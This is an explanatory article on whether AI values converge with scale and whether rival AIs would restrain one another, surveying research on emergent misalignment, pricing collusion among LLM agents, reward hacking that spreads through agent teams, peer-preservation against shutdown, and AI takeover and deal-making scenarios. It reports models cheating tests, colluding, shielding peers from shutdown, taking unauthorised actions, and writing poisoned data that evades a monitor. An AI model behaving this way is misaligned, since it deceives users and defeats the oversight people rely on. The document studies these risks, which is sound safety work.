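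Yudkowsky and Soares quote Sutton in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. They say they too care about minds of every kind and would like humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they expect a superintelligence built in a rush to be indifferent to other minds, and perhaps not even conscious. It might fill the galaxies with something worthless and prevent any alien civilisation from arising there. If they are right, the AI successors Sutton welcomes would be no improvement on us by any standard that values conscious life. Someone who welcomes replacement by AI still has to explain why the AI would have good values.

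### Do AI values converge as models grow?

If intelligence leads to moral truth, more capable models should come to agree with one another, and on something good. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then gave every outcome a score and checked how well the scores predicted the model's choices.

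Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike. Most of these models were strongly averse to gaining power by coercion. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, although the researchers did not find active resistance.

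The models converged, but not simply on morality. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models grew alike because they had learned from much of the same text. Models that learn from the same text could agree even where that text is wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) also cites a study in which models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave newer models a harder test of consistency. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote better and worse versions of each, making seven steps from worst to best. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome when it improves. On average, models passed this test in only about 60% of cases. It is a strict test, since a single small dip counts as a failure, and the choices mostly moved in the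 right direction. But the scores didn't rise steadily with size:

| Model | Passed without step-by-step reasoning | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped all three of these models but lowered the score of another, GLM-4.5. Models were least coherent about religion and personal freedom, topics that the people who wrote their training text also disagree about.

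Larger language models answer moral dilemmas more like people do. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. The distance between a model's preferences and the human average was proportional to the model's size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was only about 21% closer. This measures agreement with people, which isn't the same as being right. For example, if people prefer to save the young or those of high status, a model gets closer to them by sharing that preference.

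Greater capability doesn't seem to make models firmer in their moral views. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models and found that the more capable ones were better at resisting misleading pressure about facts, but not about morals.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's conduct can also change quickly while its moral knowledge presumably stays much the same. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on tasks that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from narrow training emergent misalignment.

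Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the controls in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none if the user had asked for it and given a reason. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the problem, and it seems to have mattered that the model was harming an unsuspecting user. Researchers at Imperial College London later got the same effect, at higher rates, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

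Researchers disagree about the cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work suggesting that the training activates a "misaligned persona" inside the model, and that general misbehaviour is a more stable result of training than misbehaviour confined to one task. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of an evil persona. They found that a model behaved worse the closer a question was to its harmful training examples in the model's internal representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour.

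Developers can't fully prevent the problem by checking training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen such data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts, it succeeded. The contest was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that harmless-looking data can make a model misaligned, but not how often this happens by accident.

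GPT-4o's extra training presumably didn't erase the information that people consider slavery wrong, but the model recommended slavery anyway. A follower of Kant could answer that GPT-4o was nowhere near intelligent enough to be fully rational, and no experiment on today's models can rule that out.

### What an optimist can make of this

Optimists can argue that AI can learn morality from people, without claiming that intelligence produces it. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with detailed knowledge of what people consider right, and they often act on it. Even the model trained on insecure code refused most harmful requests. This argument doesn't depend on moral truths, because the AI only has to pick up ordinary human decency, which includes a strong objection to killing everyone. It is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which people often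 treat as evidence that a hostile AI is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes that use of the thesis.

Emergent misalignment may even support the optimist's case, because if a little bad training can spread through a model's behaviour, a little good training might too. Evans takes this "emergent alignment" seriously, according to a summary of an interview with him by Zershaaneh Qureshi. But if Li and colleagues are right, good training may spread mainly to situations that resemble it, and a superintelligence would face many that don't.

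The optimist's case also makes safety depend on how developers train AI rather than on how intelligent it becomes. Evans considers today's chatbots a success for alignment but thinks they are nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. In his research, Claude gave a lower chance of the AI investment bubble bursting when a user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. It didn't do this for Google or OpenAI, and it didn't tell the user about the bias.

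## Would several AIs keep one another in check?

Even if developers can't make any single AI reliable, people might be safe with several AIs that watch one another. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks this is the only approach that could work, though he isn't sure it will. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that people have only ever restrained the powerful by making them compete under rules, as lawyers and companies do. He calls this reciprocal accountability. He expects that AIs will soon think too fast for humans to follow, so only other AIs will be able to catch them cheating or lying. Brin would reward AIs that catch others with more memory, processing power or access to physical resources.

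Under this plan, even an AI with no morals would behave, because other AIs would report it if it didn't, much as a dishonest accountant behaves when a rival firm is going to check the books. The plan might also keep working as AIs improve, since the AIs doing the checking would improve too.

It would protect humans only if:

- several AIs have similar strength, so that none can defeat the rest
- they really differ from one another, rather than being copies under different names
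- they have reasons to inform on each other, and these outweigh the rewards of conspiring
- the balance between them protects humans as well as AIs

### A name and an address for every AI

An AI that can copy itself endlessly is hard to hold responsible for anything. In the WIRED essay, Brin therefore wants every AI above a certain level of ability to keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and rival AIs could contact the kernel to check its identity, and would refuse to do business with it if it failed the check. AIs below that level would need a more capable one to vouch for them. Brin prefers hardware to an identity code because a clever AI could forge a code.

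In *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) opposes simply locking AIs up. He argues that confinement gives them a reason to escape, and he expects the few that succeed to be the ancestors of all later AIs. He would rather give AIs incentives to become separate individuals. A reader of his blog replied that an AI, unlike a human with a body, may not be tied to any particular machine. Registration wouldn't solve this problem, because ten AIs with ten valid kernels could still be copies of one model with one set of goals.

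Brin partly concedes the point in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that AIs can split into separate units whenever they like but may find it hard to keep those units "truly and sincerely" competing. He hopes they will make the effort because open competition has produced far more wealth and invention than rule from the top. He also suggests that the apparent absence of aliens might worry them, since it could mean that most civilisations become centralised and then stagnate. These would be good reasons for AIs to compete with one another, but they would be reasons to include humans only if humans still had something to contribute.

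### Constitutions and committees

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, takes the United States Constitution as its model. The founders cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing an ideal government, so they gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another. The chapter proposes a similar arrangement of many specialized AIs, each relying on the others to achieve most of its goals. An AI that is a small part of such a system has a reason to uphold its rules, but loses that reason if it becomes nearly as large as everything else combined.

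The US Constitution's checks and balances restrained politicians but did not protect enslaved people, and slavery remained legal for more than seventy years. A balance of power protects those who hold some of the power, and humans might hold none in a balance among AIs.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a more detailed case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He would divide a large task among many AI systems. Some would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. Humans would choose a plan, and specialised agents would carry it out while other systems monitored them. None of these systems would have to be trustworthy, so long as they didn't collude (secretly cooperate at the humans' expense).

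Drexler argues that people can make it very difficult for AIs to collude. They can use many different AIs with opposing objectives, limit how much the AIs communicate and how often they deal with each other, and arrange the work so that a single AI can foil a plot by refusing to join or by informing on the others. They can also have each AI make one decision at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. Developers have a practical reason to use different AIs anyway, since several different critics will find more mistakes than one.

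An example with invented numbers shows why the differences matter. Suppose an AI that learns of a plot has a 30% chance of reporting it, and one report is enough to stop it. If ten AIs decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the ten are copies that always decide alike, that chance is still 70%.

Developers also have reasons to ignore Drexler's advice. Agents are more useful on long jobs if they remember earlier work and talk freely to one another. And limiting AIs to certain topics may not stop them from communicating about other things. Foresight Institute describes a study in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal. It was allowed to talk about the weather, so it answered a question about Microsoft shares by mentioning clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint.

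Drexler's argument is best read as advice to people who control all the AIs involved. It doesn't show that independent agents belonging to different companies won't collude. He accepts that careless or malicious people might build something dangerous whatever everyone else does, so he also wants strong defences.

### How close are the leading AIs?

AIs can restrain one another only if the weaker ones aren't too far behind. One measure is the gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

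Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity, which matters because an AI could use hacking to sabotage its rivals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

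A lag in months can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast AI is improving. METR measures ability by the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend applied equally to leaders and followers, a leader with a lead of *m* months could handle tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long:

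| Follower | Lag | Leader's tasks are longer by | Follower's tasks, if the leader's take 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| Best American open-weight model (Ergo) | 177 days | 3.1 times | 9 hours |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months | about 3.5 times | 8 hours |

This is only an illustration, because the lags and the task lengths come from different tests. The exact task lengths are also uncertain, but that doesn't affect the ratios, which depend only on the lag and the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of 10% would put the first ratio between about 1.7 and 1.9.

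An AI that can do 15-hour jobs could probably give a rival that does 27-hour jobs some trouble. But if progress sped up until task lengths doubled every 1.8 months, the same three-month lag would let the leader do jobs about 3.2 times as long as its rival's. Such a speed-up is a real possibility. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gaps are wider.

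The leading companies also compete with each other, and the gaps between them may be smaller than the gap between them and open-weight models. Whether a gap is dangerous depends on what the leader can do before the others catch up. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a three-month lead amounts to about one generation of models. An AI that could improve itself without being retrained might gain much more in that time. Winning elections or cornering a market would probably take too long, but sabotaging a rival's computers might take days.

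The followers could join forces, too. A leader that could defeat any one of them might lose to five together, and they would have an obvious reason to cooperate once they saw it pulling ahead. A multipolar outcome, in which there are several powerful AIs and none can dominate, is therefore a serious possibility. It is less likely if a leader can improve itself faster than the others can organise.

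### Would an AI inform on its partners?

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of rewarding AIs for informing on one another. They imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who reports a plot. This may work for a while, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

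Suppose *n* AIs are plotting to seize something worth *V*, which they would share equally, and their chance of success is *p*. Each can expect *pV*/*n* from the plot, so an AI that cares only about its own gain should inform on the others if humans offer a reward larger than *pV*/*n*. While AIs are weak, *p* is close to zero and a small reward is enough. As they become stronger, *p* rises, and *V* comes to include everything humans own. Humans would eventually struggle to offer enough, and the AI would also have to trust them to pay.

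The calculation leaves out some things that favour humans. AIs that plot together might be deleted if they fail, and any of them might inform on the others first. Humans could also run sting operations, so that an AI could never be sure whether an invitation to conspire was real. These measures could make plotting not worth the risk for years, but they work much less well if AIs can find out whom to trust. Experiments on price-fixing and shared cheating give some idea of how today's AIs behave, but those AIs can't yet inspect one another's minds.

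### How AIs could strike a deal

Two hostile AIs may still prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources, a fight would destroy 20, and the first AI has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, fighting would get the first AI 48 units and the second 32. Both do better if they divide the full 100 so that the first gets between 48 and 68. Humans who had almost no chance of winning could expect almost nothing from a fight, so the AIs would have little reason to offer them a share.

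Even this simple deal can fail. The AIs have to agree on one of many possible splits, and each will want the one that suits it best. They also have to agree roughly on each one's chance of winning. If each thinks its own chance is 70%, each will demand at least 56 of the 100 units, and no split can satisfy both. Each also has to be sure that the other will keep its word.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether they are honest. Foresight Institute describes a version for AIs that can read each other's code. One AI could try to prove mathematically how the other will respond to an offer, and cooperate if the proof succeeds. Work by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that this could produce cooperation where we would normally expect betrayal. But *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) says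 that reading a real AI's code might be like humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI could also show its partner one program and run another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs might redesign themselves so that others can read them.

The AIs could also build a successor that serves them both, each watching the construction, and then hand their resources to it. This would spare them from having to decipher a finished mind, but they would have to build an AI that reliably has the goals they chose, which human developers can't yet do. Each would also need to check that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design or kept back resources of its own. A superintelligence might manage all this, but an AI could be dangerous well before it was capable of doing so.

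AIs might also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants stamps could become one AI that maximises *w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × stamps, where *w* depends on how powerful each was. This is simple if the AIs' goals are written as formulas. If the goals are spread through a neural network, as they seem to be today, nobody knows how to combine them this way.

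Dai later concluded in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that stayed under human control might lose out to alliances of AIs that didn't. An AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals would be a poor candidate for a merger, because people could undo the deal.

Humans would find it hard to join any of these arrangements. They can't let others inspect their minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could tell a fair design for a joint successor from one that would cheat them. Humans could ask a friendly AI to check the design or bargain for them, and they might do quite well if that AI had real power. But their safety would then depend on at least one powerful AI caring about them.

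AIs would probably develop the ability to make such deals gradually, and today's AIs can't merge in this way. For a time, AIs may be worse than humans at keeping promises to each other, because an AI that breaks a promise might copy itself elsewhere and return under a new name, while a person has only one body and one reputation. Brin's registered identities would make that harder, but they could also help AIs work out which partners to trust in a conspiracy.

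### Rivals who shared out a continent

Rivals can combine against outsiders without merging or reading each other's minds. European powers fought one another for centuries, but the balance of power among them usually failed to protect African kingdoms, and they took over most of the continent. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any Africans. In 1900, eight powers, including Japan and the United States, sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, though several of them were at war with one another fourteen years later.

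There were exceptions. Siam, now Thailand, lost a lot of territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France both found it useful to have a country between their colonies. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of modern rifles, many of them from Europe. So rivalry among strong powers can help a weaker one if it is useful to one of them or can make itself hard to conquer.

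Humans would have both advantages at first, since AIs would depend on power stations and factories that people run. Humans would lose these advantages if machines learned to do that work. They would also be much further behind a superintelligence than Ethiopia was behind Italy. We can't infer from the comparison how likely AIs are to act like colonial powers, but it shows that fierce competitors can collude against a third party.

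### When the rivals keep fighting

Humans could also suffer if AIs *don't* cooperate. Laos was officially neutral in the Vietnam War, but the United States dropped more than two million tons of bombs on it, partly to cut North Vietnamese supply routes. AIs at war might likewise destroy farms or power grids that people need, even if neither side had anything to gain from human deaths.

The fear of losing could start such a war. Foresight Institute warns that a country has a reason to attack first if it believes another will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, even if that belief is wrong. A balance among AIs could reduce this danger by making a takeover look impossible, but could increase it if the balance seemed about to tip.

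The outcome also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. A report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The fixes revealed the weaknesses they were meant to repair, so a model months behind the best could still do damage. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix such weaknesses, and could get the fixes to users sooner.

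Peaceful competition might also harm humans, but more slowly. For example, two AIs might start out with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other grows by 90% because it uses a tenth of its growth to help humans. Theиgenerous AI's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to about 37% after ten years and 7% after fifty. This selection could leave few powerful AIs that are friendly to humans, even if many started out friendly. The effect would weaken once there were no more resources to claim, and friendly AIs might prevent it by making every AI contribute to looking after humans.

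Most of the systems we see around us have already settled down, which can make us too optimistic about competition. After the brown tree snake reached Guam, the island's ecosystem settled into a new balance, but most of its native forest bird species were gone. Competing AIs might also reach a stable balance, but it might not include humans.

### One dominant AI or many?

Defenders of a multipolar outcome can accept much of this and still prefer many AIs to one dominant AI. If a single AI takes control, the outcome depends on whether its makers got its goals right the first time. With many AIs, developers can learn from their mistakes with early ones and build better ones later, as they have done with language models so far. Companies would also have less reason to cut corners in a race, because one that finished a few months late would lose customers rather than all influence over the future.

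A world with many AIs could tolerate a few bad ones. Foresight Institute quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comparing this to the way most people are good and together hold back the rest. The police can deal with criminals partly because criminals are a minority and can't easily destroy a city. Similarly, AIs could contain a rogue if most of them were on our side and defence was about as easy as attack. But humans would then be relying on most AIs having good values, which is more than Brin's plan was supposed to need. If all the AIs were indifferent to humans, none of them would want to protect us, however many there were.

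Better computer security and closer competition make it harder for a hostile AI to take over, but they also make it harder for a friendly AI to stop hostile rivals. People should therefore want competitors close behind the leading developer unless they trust it to build a friendly AI, in which case they may want it to have a long lead.

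## What do experiments show when AI systems deal with one another?

Nobody can test how superintelligences would treat each other, but researchers can run experiments on how today's AI systems do. Many of these experiments are about prices. Rival sellers should compete, which keeps prices down. If they collude, they earn more and customers pay higher prices. Humans would be in the customers' position if AIs that should check one another cooperated against human interests.

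### Two sellers and a hundred customers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let language models set prices for two firms that sell similar products. Each firm has its own AI agent. In each of 300 rounds, both agents choose a price and customers decide what to buy. Each agent then sees both prices and its own sales and profit, and it can leave notes for itself. The researchers tell each agent to maximise long-run profit, but they don't explain how demand works, suggest that it cooperate, or mention that its rival is an AI. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

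Suppose that each product costs $1 to make and there are 100 potential customers, some of whom buy nothing if prices are high. The game's demand formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

At $1.47, the competitive price, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. Two separate sellers would also like to charge $1.92, but each could then gain $7 by undercutting the other.

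The threat of a price war can remove this temptation. If B responded to a cut by charging $1.47 forever, A would gain $7 once and then earn $22 instead of $34 in every later round. The cut would pay only if A valued a dollar in the next round at less than about 39 cents now. So two patient sellers can keep prices high without communicating, as long as each expects the other to punish a cut.

Fish and colleagues ran the game 42 times with GPT-4, and prices typically settled above the competitive level. In half of the runs, the instructions repeated that profit was the goal. In the other half, they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first wording, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first wording already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the second wording seems to have shifted their focus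 rather than added to that information. The newer GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level.

To find out why, the researchers rewound the game and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. They also found that agents tended to lower or raise their prices after a rival did the same, as they would if they were punishing cuts and rewarding increases.

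High prices aren't inevitable, though. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording, but in only 29% with the second. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the result also depends on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that chose a new price every round, after seeing both sellers' full price history, could keep prices high, while those that saw a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally drifted towards the competitive level.

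### Which differences break collusion?

Drexler's advice for preventing collusion was to use AIs that differ from one another. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested several kinds of difference in the same pricing game, mostly with a fairly small DeepSeek model. They told "patient" agents to value future profits almost as much as present ones, and "impatient" agents to consider only the current round. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price. The other results were:

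| Sellers | Average price | Rise above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| A language model and an older learning algorithm | $1.51–1.58 | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
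| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Unequal patience weakens collusion because future losses can't deter an agent that ignores the future. Unequal data weakens it because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to punish it. In one run, the better-informed seller detected that its rival always charged about $1.60 and settled at $1.55 to take some of the rival's customers. When a language model was paired with an older algorithm that learned by trial and error, the algorithm kept changing its prices, so the model's attempts to hold a steady high price got no useful response.

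Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the price. The larger model settled on a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it. This took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two equal models. The result is a bad sign for a balance among AIs, because the leading AIs will probably differ in ability whatever anyone plans, and this kind of difference did not make the models compete.

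The result for five sellers is also less reassuring than it looks, because Keppo and colleagues measured every rise against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five under the game's formula. Measured against these lower prices, the rise was 46% with three sellers and 15% with five, so adding rivals still helped but didn't restore full competition.

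Differences between agents lowered prices less with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% more when their patience was unequal and 42% more when their data was unequal. Bichler and colleagues also found that two agents with different set-ups could both keep their prices well above cost, because one kept returning to a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly.

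A simple instruction worked much better. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, barely above cost. Garra found that a warning had a weaker effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, and that adding a competitor that set its prices at random lowered prices most. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to use either remedy.

### Is anyone enforcing the high prices?

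Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by punishing anyone who cheats. The experiments above measured the prices but gave only indirect evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel*. They copied a market while it was running, including each agent's history and the random draws to come. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for one round and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets.

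For example, suppose both sellers charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A partial response isn't enough to count as punishment, because a seller that cared only about its current profit would also lower its price, by roughly 30–45% of the cut. Its best price depends on what the other seller charges.

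Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a rival's 10% cut almost exactly, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of its eight sessions. Several of the others seemed to follow fixed rules that had little to do with their rivals. Multiplying every sum of money by ten changed how high six of seven agents set their prices relative to the competitive level, even though this is like a change of currency and shouldn't affect competition.

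Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against different rivals. One version played against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high. Another played against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to match the cuts. When each version then played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone couldn't distinguish them. But in the first pair, neither seller reacted to a price cut, so a seller could profit by undercutting the other. The second pair did react, and in four of nine training runs a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money.

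This changes how we should read the earlier results. Three of Keppo's patient agents charged $2.00, the price a monopolist with three products would charge. But $2.00 is also exactly twice the $1 cost, so the agents may just have picked a round number. The two GPT-5-mini agents charged about $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the game's formula, each would earn about $24 a round at that price, hardly more than the $22 from competing. This doesn't look like successful collusion, since customers paid much more and the agents gained very little.

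The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker too. Tran and Yu told one model to care only about the current round, which gives it no reason to collude, and its prices still followed its rival's in the way that Fish and colleagues had linked to punishment. What the agents write is also a poor guide to what they do, since several wrote about price wars or retaliation but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. The experiment with the replaced notes still shows that worrying about a price war makes an agent charge more. But the worry may be mistaken, and two sellers could both keep prices high for fear of a war that neither would start.

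Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, the model used in most of the original runs. Their forced cuts also lasted only one round, so they could have missed an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. They write that their findings "do not show that LLM agents cannot collude".

When high prices persist without any punishment for defectors, a single AI with a reason to break ranks can do so safely, which partly supports the hope that AIs will check one another. But customers can also pay too much when nobody has conspired. Reciprocal accountability relies on AIs reporting one another's misconduct, and in such a market there may be no conspiracy to report.

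### Cheating that spreads

AIs on a team can see far more of one another's conduct than rival sellers can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AIs use this information to stop cheating or to copy it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The agents were told not to write code that tricked the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating code had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those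 that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

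Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents he had planted kept quiet, and 12% if the honest agents posted warnings.

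A teammate's cheat could show an agent both that cheating is acceptable and how to do it. Both effects probably matter. The label changed agents' behaviour even when the code was identical, so permission matters, but many agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. Neither effect requires the agents to conspire or even to care about one another.

The habit didn't always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

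Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the teams consisted of copies that tended to make the same choice. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 saw in 84 cases that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. A mixed team might therefore include a model that reliably reports such problems, but it would be hard to know in advance which one. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

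The agents also had nothing to gain by exposing a teammate, so these experiments don't test whether Brin's plan, which depends on rewards for informers, would work. They do show that AIs won't reliably police one another just because they can see what the others are doing and know the rules.

### Is it solidarity?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that AI models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown, although nobody had told them to.

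*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers wondered whether this might be "something resembling AI solidarity". They also suggested that models may simply have a general aversion to harming other agents. Some critics think the experiment's set-up produced the result, and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* describes this criticism and quotes a reply from Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, who said they had never claimed the models had a "genuine peer-preservation motivation".

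*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed that models protected other AIs from shutdown, but found that they protected human employees from being fired about as much. This result fits a general reluctance to cause harm better than loyalty to other AIs.

Models may still favour others from their own family. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that five leading models often behaved as if they cared about one another's welfare. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this more for models from their own family. The researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether concern for the other model was the cause. They warn that such concern, if real, could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate.

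An AI that won't recommend shutting down a dangerous system is a poor safeguard, whether it acts from loyalty to other AIs or kindness towards everyone. The motive matters more if the AI gains power over people, because kindness would give it a reason to spare us and loyalty to other AIs would not.

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they built a message board and took unauthorised actions to help their peers, according to *Peer preservation in LLMs*. The agents didn't restrain one another, but Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether regard for their peers played any part. They may simply have found that sharing information helped them finish their tasks.

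### From today's agents to superintelligence

Today's AI systems don't restrain one another by default, but people can often get them to do it better. A company that runs a team of agents can use a mix of models, hide its tests from the agents, and make sure warnings arrive before bad work is accepted. These measures may be enough while the agents are weak and people still control the records, the rewards and the off switch.

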